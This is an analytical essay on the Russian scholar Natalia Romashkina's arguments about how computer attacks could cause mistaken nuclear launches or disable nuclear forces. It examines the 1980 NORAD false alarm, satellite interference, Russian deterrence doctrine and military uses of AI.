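# Natalia Romashkina on cyber threats to nuclear command and control

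## Who Romashkina is and what she means by strategic stability

Natalia Romashkina is a Russian political scientist who writes about computer attacks on nuclear forces. She heads the information security group at the Primakov National Research Institute of World Economy and International Relations (IMEMO), part of the Russian Academy of Sciences in Moscow, according to IMEMO's *Group of Information Security Problems*. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Natalia Romashkina* lists a doctorate in political science, the title of professor and corresponding membership of the Academy of Military Science. Her main claim is that computer attacks make nuclear war by mistake more likely, above all attacks on the systems that warn leaders of an enemy launch and transmit their orders. Like Russian diplomats, she prefers the term "information and communication technologies" (ICT) to "cyber".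 ICT covers computers, networks and the information they carry.

### The works and who wrote them

Her definition of strategic stability goes back to a 2008 book, *Strategic Stability in the Modern System of International Relations*, published by Nauka in Moscow. Ten years later, she took up its link to computers in a series of short Russian articles. In *Информационная безопасность как часть проблемы обеспечения стратегической стабильности* ("Information security as part of the problem of ensuring strategic stability"), published in the journal *Strategicheskaya stabilnost*, Romashkina (2018) observes that many states now treat information space as a domain of combat alongside land, sea, air and near-earth space. She writes that the greatest worry is the security of the systems that control nuclear weapons. In *Global Military Political Problems in International Informational Security*,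 Romashkina (2019) argues that threats to military facilities are growing and that states need common rules of behavior, which Russia has been seeking at the UN. That article appeared in the cybersecurity journal *Voprosy kiberbezopasnosti*, which also published a 2020 article on strategic risks that she wrote with Dmitry Stefanovich, a colleague at IMEMO.

Readers who don't know Russian have three main texts by Romashkina. In 2019 she wrote an essay on strategic instability for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (Romashkina 2022) is an annex to a US-Russian expert dialogue that the Stimson Center in Washington published. *Information Technologies and International Security* (Romashkina, Markov and Stefanovich 2023) is the longest, a 111-page monograph that reuses material from a Russian monograph the same three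 people published in 2020.

In the 2023 book, Romashkina wrote the first chapter, on diplomacy, and section 4.1, which contains the book's theory of strategic stability. Stefanovich wrote the chapter on supercomputers and section 4.2, on how an attacker could get at each part of the nuclear forces, and provided most of the book's detail on how an attack on a missile force might work. Alexei Markov, a doctor of technical sciences, wrote about software flaws and about attribution, the problem of establishing who carried out an attack. Romashkina and Stefanovich jointly signed the newest text, a chapter on artificial intelligence in military affairs in Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues (2026), *Strategic Review 2025*, so their contributions to it cannot be separated.

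### From detection to order

The systems she worries about form a chain that starts with early warning. Satellites watch for the heat of rocket engines and can report a launch very soon after it happens. Ground radars detect the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon, and give a better idea of where it is going. Duty officers compare these reports, judge whether the attack is real and pass their assessment to the country's leaders. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to reach its target, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less, so the leaders have minutes to decide. If they order a launch, the order goes out over several separate channels to crews in command posts, submarines and aircraft, who check that it is genuine before acting.

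Western writers call the people, procedures, computers and links in this chain nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. The Russian term is "automated battle management systems". Stefanovich, in his part of the book by Romashkina and colleagues, notes that the nuclear forces have separate control circuits, but every decision at some stage reaches the highest political and military leadership. A country's response can therefore fail in two ways. False information can travel up the chain, and leaders may then order a launch against an attack that is not happening. A valid order can also fail to travel down the chain, which makes the weapons useless as a deterrent.

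### Two definitions of stability

During the Cold War, strategic stability meant a state of relations between the nuclear powers in which neither had an incentive to strike first. If a country can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker, the attacker knows it would gain nothing by going first. The PIR Center, a Moscow think tank, treats the Cold War term as a synonym for the stability of mutual deterrence. The definition is still in use. In *Introduction*, an essay that opens a roundtable on new technologies, Trinkunas and Lin (2026) say that stability exists when rivals deter each other and have no rational incentive to escalate to nuclear use during a conflict.

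Romashkina accepts this as far as it goes. Nuclear weapons still exist, so in her view the old understanding is as relevant as it ever was. But it describes two opposing powers and one type of weapon, and she thinks the world has outgrown both limits. Her own definition takes in the whole military and political system. That system is strategically stable if peace, by which she means the absence of large-scale war, lasts within it for a given period despite constant disturbances. The disturbances are her "destabilizing factors". (The English version of the 2019 essay has "a state of the world" where the 2023 text has "a state of peace". The Russian word *mir* means both, so this is very likely a translator's slip and not a change of mind.)

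Besides differing in scope, the older definition concerns motives, specifically whether a rational leader would see any advantage in striking first, while Romashkina's concerns an outcome, however it comes about. Suppose neither side wants war or would gain from it, but a corrupted warning system leads one of them to believe that missiles are on the way. The balance of forces has not changed. On a strict reading of the Cold War definition, relations were stable until the false alarm, whereas on Romashkina's definition the system had a weakness all along. This makes her definition more useful for studying computer attacks, because the danger she has in mind is mostly of this kind.

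Her definition is harder to apply to the present than the Cold War test, however. An analyst can apply the Cold War test at any time by looking at the arsenals and asking what a first strike would achieve, but can tell whether peace has lasted for a given period only when the period is over. Taken literally, her definition would count the whole Cold War as stable, including the week in October 1962 when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over missiles in Cuba. For an analyst to say anything useful about the present, the definition needs to include a probability, and Romashkina does speak of levels of stability, with a higher level meaning that a large-scale war is less likely.

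### What "for a given period" implies

Some invented figures, which are not Romashkina's, show how much then depends on the period. If the chance of a large-scale war is the same every year, *p*, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Over 50 years, that comes to about 4.9% with a yearly chance of 0.1%, and about 9.5% with a yearly chance of 0.2%.

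These two worlds would look almost the same in any single year, but over half a century their risks of catastrophe differ by close to five percentage points. The period can also determine whether a system meets a given standard. If governments agreed to tolerate a total risk of 5%, a system with a 0.2% yearly chance of catastrophe would stay within that limit over 25 years, with a risk of about 4.9%, but far exceed it over 50. Romashkina often writes of a "necessary and sufficient" level of stability, but the phrase has no definite meaning unless both the period and the tolerable risk are specified. She specifies neither in the 2019 essay or the 2023 monograph.

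The arithmetic is of course too tidy. Real danger bunches up in crises, so a constant yearly chance is at best an average.

In both texts, Romashkina calls for shared methods of assessing the level of strategic stability, both qualitative and, above all, quantitative, and says that states must first agree on criteria. She objects to the usual diplomatic talk of "maintaining" or "strengthening" stability, and wants professionals to speak of ensuring it at a level they can assess. But neither text contains an index, a scale or any other measure of stability, or a way to weigh one destabilizing factor against another. The 2023 text cites the 2008 book for the definition, but cites no work for a method of calculation.

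This gap is hard to fill. Even the narrower Cold War concept relies on a level of "unacceptable damage" that, the PIR Center remarks, all attempts to quantify have failed to pin down, though it is clearly very low, perhaps a few dozen delivered warheads or even single ones. Cold War analysts could at least estimate how many warheads would survive a first strike. Romashkina's version would need the probability of large-scale war from every cause, which is hard to estimate from history. Eighty years without such a war would have a probability of about 92% if the yearly chance were 0.1%, and about 85% if it were 0.2%, so a peaceful record of that length is consistent with either figure.

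Romashkina blames Washington for the lack of agreed criteria for strategic stability. She wrote in 2023 that Russia and the United States stopped discussing them in the mid-1990s because the American side saw no need, but she cites no source for this. Her claim that the two countries no longer mean the same thing by the term is much less controversial. She made it in the Stimson annex, and the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a US think tank, likewise described the erosion of an understanding that both sides had once shared.

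### The destabilizing factors

In place of a measure there is a list. The 2023 monograph has twelve destabilizing factors, which fall into five groups:

- Treaties and the balance of power. The United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and no formal talks are under way on what should follow New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic arsenals. China has become a third center of power and takes no part in nuclear disarmament. More states have missiles, and more may acquire nuclear weapons.
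- Doctrines. Nuclear states have adopted policies that are supposed to strengthen deterrence but in her view lower the threshold for nuclear use. NATO has decided that a computer attack can trigger its mutual defense clause.
- Weapons. Here she puts US missile defense, precise non-nuclear weapons with a strategic role, low-yield nuclear weapons, and the basing of nuclear and conventional missiles on the same platforms, where an opponent could mistake one for the other.
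- Space. States are developing ways to disable or destroy satellites, including those that give early warning, and may station weapons in orbit.
- Psychology. Societies and political elites have lost their fear of nuclear war.

Much of this was familiar in Moscow before she wrote about it. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Russian defense establishment was already complaining in the early 2000s about non-nuclear precision strikes, space weapons, cyberwarfare and the arsenals of third countries. Her list is also one-sided, since she blames the United States or NATO by name for treaty withdrawals, missile defense and a risky ICT doctrine but doesn't blame Russia for anything. In 2019 she described the psychological factor as a failing of "Western society" in particular, but by 2023 she had dropped the word "Western".

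Some of the evidence behind the list of factors is also flawed. To show the spread of ballistic missiles, the monograph reprints a table of 39 states that have them, including Serbia and Montenegro, which split into two countries in 2006. The table doesn't separate missiles by range or warhead, so it cannot show whether the nuclear danger has grown. The list of factors is useful as an inventory of what worries Russian specialists, but a reader cannot tell from it whether stability is now half what it was in 1990 or only a little lower, or which factor matters most.

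### Does ICT cause these factors or aggravate them?

Romashkina's account is distinctive in the role she gives ICT across the whole list, though her wording on this has shifted. In the 2019 essay, she wrote that analysis shows all the destabilizing factors to be "due to the development of ICTs". A few lines later, she made the milder claim that the destructive use of ICT enhances each of them. In her section of the 2023 monograph, she makes only the milder claim, writing that ICT aggravates, complicates and modifies problems that have always existed in keeping nuclear weapons secure.

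The 2019 claim, if the English translation is faithful, does not fit the items on her own list. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defenses that the treaty forbade. It already had low-yield nuclear weapons in the 1950s. China's rise as a military power has many causes, and computing is at most one of them. Software plays a part in nearly all modern weapons, but that does not mean it caused these problems.

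The 2023 claim is much easier to defend and fits her definition better. If the system already carries some yearly risk of war, ICT can matter a great deal over a long period just by raising that risk, as from 0.1% to 0.2% in the invented example. But the word "all" goes too far, because she has a plausible mechanism for only some of the factors. An intruder could blind a warning satellite or feed it false data. A launch from a platform that carries both nuclear and conventional missiles is harder to interpret when the sensors themselves are suspect. The 2019 essay even links the loss of fear to ICT, since networks spread the idea of a winnable "small" nuclear war quickly and cheaply. She describes no comparable mechanism for the collapse of treaties or the growing number of nuclear states. Her case is strongest for factors that work through what leaders see, what they believe about it, and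 whether their orders get through.

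## How a computer attack could lead to a mistaken nuclear launch

Romashkina's central worry is what she calls an erroneous authorized launch. Leaders order it through the proper channels because they believe something false, for example that enemy missiles are already in the air. The codes and locks that stop a rogue officer from firing a missile would not prevent this, because the order is genuine.

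In her section of the book she wrote with colleagues, Romashkina calls this danger "Problem 2" and ranks it as the most serious of three problems that ICT creates for strategic stability. She writes that militaries have had to guard against mistaken launches since they built the first missiles, and that the probability of one is never zero. Both the United States and the Soviet Union had technical failures and human errors that could have provoked a launch. With ICT, an adversary might be able to deliberately cause the kind of error that used to happen by chance.

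### Three ways in

Romashkina names three points of entry: the early warning system, the command posts of Russia's land-based missile force, and the command and communication systems in general. She gives each one line and leaves out the steps between an intrusion and a launch. The English wording is also unclear. It refers to "implementation" into communication systems, which is probably a literal rendering of the Russian *vnedrenie*, a word that can also mean infiltration.

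An intruder could cause a false warning by corrupting the data that reaches a warning center, so that a launch appears where there was none. If the duty officers believe it, so may the country's leaders, who have only minutes to decide whether to fire back. The pressure is greatest on a country that plans to launch on warning, before any enemy warhead has exploded. Russia has adopted this posture, according to *Cyber Factors of Strategic Stability* (2020), an article by Karasev, another IMEMO researcher. An attacker might also deceive the sensors themselves without breaking into a computer, which Stefanovich counts as a separate type of attack.

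It is less clear how interference at the missile force's command posts could lead to a mistaken launch. Crews might believe a forged order, but that launch would only look authorized, since no one in authority would have ordered it, and Romashkina does not explain how a forgery would get past the crews' checks. Her term better fits a second possibility. If a command post falls silent or sends false reports, the leaders above it may conclude that an attack has begun to destroy their missiles, and order the rest to fire. In an earlier essay for the Russian International Affairs Council, Stefanovich wrote that a total absence of signals could lead troops to launch, just as a false signal could. He regarded as science fiction the popular fear that an intruder could turn a training simulation into a real launch, because the training and combat systems are separate.

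Her third item, intrusion into command and communication systems in general, overlaps with the other two because warning centers and command posts belong to the same chain. But it also covers what leaders know about their own forces. An intruder who corrupts status reports or cuts links could convince a government that it is about to lose the ability to give orders, and that government might fire while it still can, even if no one has reported an incoming missile. Chen Dongxiao, head of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, describes this pressure in a foreword to *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* by Levite, Lyu and colleagues (2021), a joint Chinese and American study.

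### Doubt, high alert and delegation

An attack can be dangerous even if it plants no false information. Romashkina argues that intrusions make commanders less confident that their control systems work, and in her 2019 essay she lists this loss of confidence alongside false information as a cause of mistaken launch. She does not consider that doubt could also make leaders more cautious. Officers who distrust their screens have a reason to wait, and may attribute a launch report to the intrusion. The effect of doubt depends largely on whether leaders are more afraid of launching on a false alarm or of losing the ability to launch.

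Stefanovich points out that nearly identical software can be used for spying or sabotage, and that an attacker who has got in with a harmless program may later replace it with a destructive one. A defender who finds the program cannot tell whether to expect spying or sabotage and may retaliate, not necessarily with a cyberattack. In another foreword to the study by Levite and colleagues, Thomas Carothers of the Carnegie Endowment says that officials who detect an intrusion may well assume the worst and feel pressure to strike first.

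Stefanovich, not Romashkina, argues that the high alert status of nuclear forces makes the vulnerability of their control systems worse. But he does not conclude that Russia and the United States should take their missiles off high alert. Missiles that can launch quickly guarantee retaliation, which deters a first strike, and he says the leaders of both countries think this guarantee outweighs the risk of an accidental launch.

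Stefanovich is more worried about other nuclear powers, which might fear that a computer attack would cut their leaders off from their weapons. Such a country could authorize lower-level commanders to fire on their own, and one of them could then start a nuclear war over a false alarm. He says this danger grows in proportion to the number of commanders.

If commanders make mistakes independently, the chance of a mistaken launch rises roughly in proportion to their number. The formula for the risk of war over many years applies, with commanders in place of years. For illustration, if each of ten commanders has a 0.1% chance of firing by mistake during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. But a computer attack could send the same false warning to all ten. They would then tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance of any mistaken launch would rise less than in proportion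 to the number of commanders, but a mistake would be more likely to involve several of them at once.

### Blaming the wrong country

Romashkina adds that an attacker can operate under a false flag, leaving evidence that points to someone else. If a third party broke into a Russian command network during a crisis with the United States and made the intrusion look American, Moscow might read it as the first step in a nuclear attack. One purpose of a cyberattack that Stefanovich lists is to get an enemy to use its nuclear weapons unintentionally, mainly against a third country.

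Markov, who wrote the book's section on attribution, distinguishes technical attribution, which traces where an attack came from, from legal attribution, which assigns responsibility to a state. He rates the reliability of the first as high and the second as low. An investigation has to establish how the attack worked, how the attackers organized it and what their motive might have been. He notes that false flags often backfire because attackers do not control all the traces they leave.

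That is reassuring only if investigators have time. Karasev observes that existing technology cannot identify the source of an attack quickly and accurately, and that time may be critical under a launch-on-warning policy. Still, a leader with minutes to decide cares much more about whether missiles are coming than about who broke into a computer. A false-flag attack seems more dangerous in the days before, when each side is trying to work out what the other intends.

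The two sides may not accept the same evidence, either. Markov says that US organizations publish 90% of the public reports attributing attacks, and that Russia and many other countries reject American findings. His account is partisan, since he presents accusations against Russia as groundless and the American role as a bid for dominance. But it illustrates why Moscow would be unlikely to believe a US denial during a crisis, however good the forensic evidence.

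### Fewer steps to nuclear war

Strategists describe the steps from a dispute up to nuclear war as an "escalation ladder", and leaders can still stop at each step. Romashkina argues that information and communications technology (ICT) shortens the ladder. If a country expects an attack to disable its military systems, its leaders have less incentive to look for alternatives to force and find it harder to signal their intentions. She illustrates the change with two diagrams from a 2020 conference paper, one for classical warfare and one for warfare that makes combined use of ICT. She also thinks a shorter ladder may tempt a country to try to win without suffering retaliation.

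Official policy partly supports Romashkina's view. Stefanovich cites Russia's 2020 nuclear deterrence principles, which allow a nuclear response to an attack on critical state or military sites if it would undermine the country's ability to retaliate. He says Russian experts widely take this to include computer attacks. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review likewise counted attacks on nuclear command or warning systems as "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". Under such policies, a computer intrusion into nuclear command could bring a conflict directly to the nuclear threshold.

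The temptation also has some experimental support. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes a wargame study that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer published in 2023. In a tense crisis, many players who had a way into their opponent's nuclear command used it. In one scenario, between 11% and 21% of the groups with such an exploit launched a nuclear attack. The side with the advantage launched these attacks deliberately, so they provide little evidence about whether the victim of an intrusion would fire by mistake.

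Levite and colleagues give reasons to doubt that computer attacks always speed up escalation. They usually do less damage than conventional weapons, and their effects are often temporary. They can also stay secret, in which case the victim's leaders face no public pressure to respond. This argument is good for espionage and minor sabotage but weaker for attacks on nuclear command, because both the United States and Russia have left open the possibility of responding to those with nuclear weapons.

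### The false alarm of June 1980

Romashkina refers to past failures without analyzing any. A US false alarm in June 1980, which is not her example, shows how a warning system can mislead the people who rely on it and how they can catch the error.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that monitors missile warnings, regularly sent other command posts test-like messages that normally gave the number of missiles launched as zero. On 3 June some of the zeros turned into twos, so the messages showed first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The Pentagon blamed a faulty 46-cent chip and poor message design.

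Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, sent crews to their aircraft and had them start the engines. The president's airborne command post taxied into position but did not take off. A similar aircraft in the Pacific took off, although officers had by then decided the warning was false.

Several checks kept the alarm from going further. Budura (1980) records in an internal military timeline, *3/6 June False Indications*, that Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon saw different numbers of missiles at different times, while NORAD's own displays showed none. No satellite or radar had detected a launch. Officers at the command posts compared their information and called off the alert. The bombers had stayed on the ground, so the first response was easy to reverse.

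The fault recurred three days later, while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the cause. Some bomber crews again started their engines, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that this time the president's airborne command post did not move. The military then tightened the rules so that Strategic Air Command would hold off until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or data arrived directly from the sensors.

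(The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* adds a famous scene to the events of 3 June, in which President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wakes to a 3 a.m. call about a Soviet attack. The National Security Archive dates the call to November 1979. This is more likely, since the account it quotes blames exercise tapes, which belong to the earlier false alarm.)

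A deliberate attack would strain some of these checks more than others. The chip put different numbers on different screens, whereas a capable attacker would try to make the numbers match. To defeat the comparison with the sensors, the attacker would have to corrupt both satellites and radars, which work on different principles, or the place where their data are combined. An attack on communications could interrupt the conferences between command posts. And if officers already suspected an intrusion, they would be less reassured by sensors that detected nothing, because they might wonder whether someone had blinded the sensors.

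Unlike a faulty chip, an attacker can also choose when to cause a false alarm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a warning always appears during a real attack and also appears on one in 10,000 occasions when there is no attack. If officers think the chance of an attack at a given moment is one in a million, a warning should raise their estimate to only about 1%. If a severe crisis has already led them to put the chance at one in a thousand, the same warning should raise it to about 91%. Officers who reason correctly could therefore believe a false alarm during a crisis that they would dismiss in calmer times.

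Keeping the first response reversible would be the most reliable check, because it works even when no one knows whether the warning is true. But the other side may see the bombers preparing. In 1980, journalists asked whether Soviet officers might react to the American alert and set off a chain reaction. A US defense official would not rule it out, and could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

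Specialists still disagree about how close the system came to failing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured Carter that human safeguards left "no chance" of irretrievable action. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The National Security Archive cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that officials blamed a cheap chip for faults in the design of the command system. He also argues that the outcome could have been worse if political tensions had been higher or a Soviet missile test had coincided with the alarm. Bruce Blair, who studied nuclear command, thought that US launch-under-attack plans from the late 1970s had weakened an older safeguard, the need to confirm that an attack was really happening.

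The episode supports Romashkina on the important point that a small computer fault can send a false attack warning to several command posts and set nuclear forces in motion. It supports her less on the remaining steps, since there is no sign that anyone came close to ordering a launch.

### How likely is it?

In 2019 Romashkina described the influence of ICT on decisions about nuclear use as the most serious threat in existence, "not in theory but in fact". In 2023 she called the threat from false information the most serious, "though still unlikely". Both statements can be true, since a danger can be real but improbable. But she also wrote in 2019 that the probability of a mistaken launch had grown, and she doesn't estimate that probability or explain her change in tone in either text.

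Her evidence is thin. Past technical failures show that warning systems make mistakes, but not that an enemy can produce a convincing false warning. She also cites a Russian defense ministry announcement that the missile force would switch completely to digital data transmission by 2020, which the 2023 book still presents as a forecast. Digital equipment gives an attacker more software to exploit, but an outsider may not be able to reach it.

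Neither of Romashkina's two texts cites a case of an intruder reaching nuclear command. Stefanovich's earlier essay cites a 2010 incident, in which 50 US intercontinental missiles went offline at once, as an example of something similar to a computer attack, but he adds that there is no reliable public information on the cause. The incident made the missiles temporarily unavailable, which is different from provoking their launch. Karasev concludes that any assessment of how new technologies affect nuclear command can only be hypothetical for now, and says that secrecy makes the real level of threat hard to judge. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, because a government that found an intruder in its nuclear command would have good reason to keep quiet.

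The best argument that the risk is small is that these systems are unusually hard to attack. Militaries often build them for a single purpose and keep them off public networks. Some of the equipment is so old that it offers few openings for hidden functions. Stefanovich thinks the low-tech storage media used in nuclear forces, though often joked about, may be among the most effective protections available. He considers an attack through public networks unlikely unless a unit breaks every rule by connecting internal equipment to them. He also expects fear of computer attacks to make states protect their control networks better, which would help stability.

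Karasev replies that these advantages are disappearing. Upgrades and repairs can introduce new vulnerabilities, suppliers can pass on compromised parts, and an insider can carry malicious software into an isolated network. Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment, got into isolated facilities, possibly on an employee's storage device. Karasev also cites a 2018 US audit that found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the major weapons programs tested between 2012 and 2017. According to officials who spoke to *The New York Times*, the programs included the new American missile submarine and the planned replacement for US land-based missiles.

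Stuxnet is good evidence that an attacker could get into an isolated system, but much weaker evidence that an attacker could persuade a government to launch. Its makers had to damage machines, while someone trying to cause a nuclear war with a false warning would have to deceive several groups of people at once, for long enough to get an order out, and probably during a crisis.

Romashkina suggests one technical protection, quantum cryptography, which uses the physics of particles to reveal whether someone has tampered with a message in transit. It could make links between command posts safer, but it cannot detect a message that was already false when it entered the link, as in June 1980, when the false numbers came from NORAD's own equipment.

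## Attacks that disable nuclear forces, and what AI adds

A computer attack could also prevent a launch. If it disabled a country's missiles or cut them off from their commanders, the country could not retaliate and would lose its deterrent. Romashkina calls this "Problem 1" in her section of the book she wrote with colleagues. She thinks such an attack is becoming more likely, and that the prospect of one already affects disarmament.

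Romashkina thinks governments might take the vulnerability as a reason to cut their arsenals faster. But she thinks they are more likely to modernize on a large scale, with more sophisticated and better protected systems, and so start an arms race in quality, numbers or both.

She cites no country that has built weapons for this reason, and extra weapons would help only against some attacks. Suppose a country wants 50 working missiles (all figures here are invented). If an attack has a 20% chance of disabling each missile independently, the country needs about 63 to have 50 left on average. But if a single intrusion has a 20% chance of disabling the whole force, there is a 20% chance that no missiles will fire, even if the country has a thousand. A second command channel, fully separate and equally vulnerable, would cut that chance to 4%, and a third would cut it to 0.8%. A government that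 worries about its command system therefore has good reason to buy more channels but little reason to buy more missiles, which fits a race in quality better than a race in numbers.

Extra command channels need not threaten anyone, and Stefanovich expects better protection of this kind to help stability. Romashkina's pessimism makes more sense if rivals cannot tell whether a government is protecting its command system or preparing for war. Governments often improve their command links while buying new missiles and submarines, and an opponent has to judge these changes together.

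### Left of launch

American strategists call attempts to stop missiles before they fly "left of launch", because they sit to the left of the launch on a timeline. Missile defense comes after the launch. Stefanovich discusses the idea in the 2023 book as "launch prevention".

Romashkina distinguishes five kinds of attack: malicious software sent through a network, malicious software on a storage device, jamming and other electronic warfare, hidden functions built into components, and deception of sensors. An enemy agent could in principle get an infected storage device into any nuclear force, though less easily into submarines, aircraft and mobile launchers on patrol. But forces on patrol are easier to jam because they have left the layered defenses of their bases. Jamming could cut their communications, distort their targeting data or perhaps stop a launch. Hidden functions are more likely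 in mass-produced weapons, especially those with non-nuclear or export versions, because an enemy has more chances to study the design.

This variety makes it hard to disable everything at once, and an attacker would have to disable nearly everything. If an attack disabled 95% of 400 warheads, 20 would remain, which could still be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. If missile defense then stopped three quarters of the 20, five would get through. A computer attack is therefore most dangerous when combined with other weapons. US missile defense, which is on Romashkina's list of destabilizing factors, looks more threatening to Moscow if a computer attack could first disable some of Russia's missiles.

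Fear of such an attack can do harm even if no attack comes. Each side can count the other's missile silos from space, but it cannot count the secret ways into its own networks. Its rival cannot reveal one without having it closed, and cannot prove that it has found none. A cautious government may therefore plan to launch sooner, give lower commanders more authority or build more weapons, and the first two of these make a mistaken launch more likely.

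Secrecy should also restrain the attacker, who cannot fully test the attack and may lose access through a routine software update. Many players in the wargame study by Schneider and colleagues took that risk anyway, though a prudent leader would not stake a country's survival on such an attack.

### Satellites

Romashkina ranks interference with satellites, whether by weapons that destroy them or computer attacks that disrupt them, among the most serious threats to strategic stability. In a short 2023 conference paper, she calls interference with early warning satellites the most dangerous computer threat to any satellite, because it raises the risk of a mistaken launch. Even an attack that only blinded the satellites would leave leaders less time, since ground radars detect a missile later.

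Her articles on space deal largely with the wartime use of working satellites, rather than with how easily someone could hack one. The abstract of a 2022 article refers to the "illegal destructive use" of satellites during hostilities, by which she chiefly means Western help for Ukraine. In a longer article from 2024, she writes that Ukrainian forces have several thousand terminals for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, and use them to control drones and receive intelligence. She quotes an estimate by Sergei Shoigu, then Russia's defense minister, that more than 70 military and 200 civilian satellites were locating Russian units. She asks whether a country that supplies such information has joined the war.

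In the 2024 article, Romashkina notes that the US system of protected military communication satellites serves both strategic forces and conventional forces in the field. If Russia jammed or hacked one of these satellites to gain a battlefield advantage, it would also interfere with American nuclear communications, and US commanders might not know which effect it intended. This gives some support to her view that a massive attack on satellites could remove steps from the escalation ladder.

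She also stresses how unequal countries are in space. By her figures, the United States owns 63% of about 6,000 satellites, China 10% and Russia about 3%. She sees this as a sign of American dominance, but it also means the United States has the most to lose from attacks on satellites. She recommends a larger Russian constellation, stronger military units for information security and measures to stop an opponent from gaining superiority in space. American planners could easily see these steps as part of the race she warns about. Her 2023 paper also called for legally binding rules against an arms race in space, but her 2024 article does not recommend them.

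Romashkina's section of the 2023 book describes one actual case of satellite interference, and her account of it is wrong. She writes that interference with a US military satellite came to light for the first time in June 2018, when an American security company found that hidden code in the control system had allowed someone to change the satellite's orbit and intercept sensitive data. She cites a story by the Russian news agency TASS.

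Symantec's own report, *Thrip*, describes a campaign launched from three computers in China. The attackers targeted a satellite communications operator, which Symantec does not name, and infected computers that ran software for monitoring and controlling satellites. The report mentions no military satellite or change of orbit, and it contains no evidence that anyone intercepted a satellite's data. Menn (2018), in the Reuters story *China-based campaign breached satellite, defense companies*, reports that the researchers could not say what communications, if any, the hackers took. The changed orbit probably began as a hypothetical. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Cyberattack on satellite communications companies* (2018), a summary from a Russian security firm, describes it only as something the infection could have made possible.

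The real case still supports the weaker claim that intruders can reach the ground computers an operator uses to control its satellites. Symantec thought the likely motive was espionage but did not rule out disruption. The operator was commercial, however, so the case does not show that anyone could get into a military early warning network.

### Can nuclear weapons deter computer attacks?

Romashkina's "Problem 3" is whether nuclear weapons could prevent computer attacks on armed forces and other critical infrastructure. She calls it purely theoretical so far, but expects it to become more pressing as the nuclear and information spheres become more entangled.

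A threat of nuclear retaliation for an attack on a power grid or banking system would be hard to believe, because a nuclear strike would be wildly disproportionate, especially if no one could prove who was responsible. The threat is more believable for attacks on nuclear command, and Russia already has a published policy on them. Under paragraph 19c of its 2020 deterrence principles, Russia could use nuclear weapons in response to an "attack" on critical sites on which nuclear retaliation depends. Stefanovich says specialists take these sites to include civilian and military command posts, the nuclear forces' battle management system and other infrastructure, and early warning systems. The Russian word that the official English version translates as "attack", *vozdeistvie*, covers any action that affects something, so it includes a computer intrusion more naturally.

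Vladimir Putin approved a new version in November 2024, which leaves the condition covering computer attacks on nuclear command essentially unchanged. The more important changes lower the threshold for a nuclear response to conventional attack. Under the 2020 text, Russia might respond to conventional aggression with nuclear weapons if the very existence of the state was at stake. The 2024 text requires only a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity, and applies the same test to Belarus.

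A completely successful attack of this kind would leave Russia unable to carry out its threat. The threat is therefore credible only against an attack that fails in part or that Russia discovers early, which gives Moscow a reason to act before it knows how bad the damage is. An intruder who wanted only to spy could provoke the same reaction. Neither version specifies how much disruption would be enough. This vagueness may well be deliberate, since a rival who does not know the threshold may be more cautious, but it also makes the threshold easier to cross by accident.

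Stefanovich finds much less to link computer attacks with nuclear use in the public policies of China, France and Britain. France deliberately leaves unclear what counts as the "vital interests" its nuclear weapons protect. British officials acknowledge the danger to nuclear command, but he finds no sign that they would count a computer attack among the extreme threats their nuclear weapons are meant to deter. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and he has trouble finding any such link in its public documents. "Problem 3" is still less theoretical than Romashkina suggests. Russia's declared policy covers attacks that would impair its nuclear response. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review was broader. Its definition of "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks" included attacks on civilian population or infrastructure as well as on nuclear forces and their command. It did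 not specify the means of attack, so a computer attack with severe enough effects could qualify.

### From one more target to a tool

In her 2019 essay and her section of the 2023 book, Romashkina treats artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as another system that an intruder could attack. The book mentions it alongside remotely controlled weapons and other autonomous systems that add to the threat. In a late 2023 article, however, she treats AI as useful for checking the condition of satellites, managing large constellations and processing images.

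In his section of the 2023 book, Stefanovich thought AI could help early warning officers assess the scale and source of an attack, and help commanders move their forces out of its way. But he saw that an officer might formally remain in charge while basing every judgment on the machine's proposals. Anyone who corrupted the data would then be steering the officer's decisions. He considered fully automatic nuclear retaliation technically feasible, and thought a government might well adopt it if strategic stability deteriorated quickly. In that case, he wrote, computer attacks would carry "completely apocalyptic risks".

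The chapter that Romashkina and Stefanovich wrote for the volume by Bogdanov and colleagues gives AI's benefits much more room. It is closer to his earlier section than to hers, though they signed it jointly and do not say who wrote what. They sort the uses of AI in nuclear forces into five groups:

- improving the system that warns of a missile attack;
- making nuclear command and control more resilient, in peacetime and in war;
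- choosing better patrol routes for aircraft, mobile missiles, surface ships and submarines;
- planning strikes, which includes adjusting target lists and estimating the chance of getting past enemy defenses;
- making logistics more efficient.

They think the greatest strategic danger may come from AI that finds and tracks nuclear forces in real time. (The English text has "targeting capabilities for nuclear weapons", which could also mean helping nuclear weapons find their targets, but the sentences after it are about weapons that could reach an enemy's nuclear forces.) Mobile launchers and submarines are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. Large constellations of small satellites supply far more images and signals than people could search, and AI could sort through this data fast enough to direct a strike.

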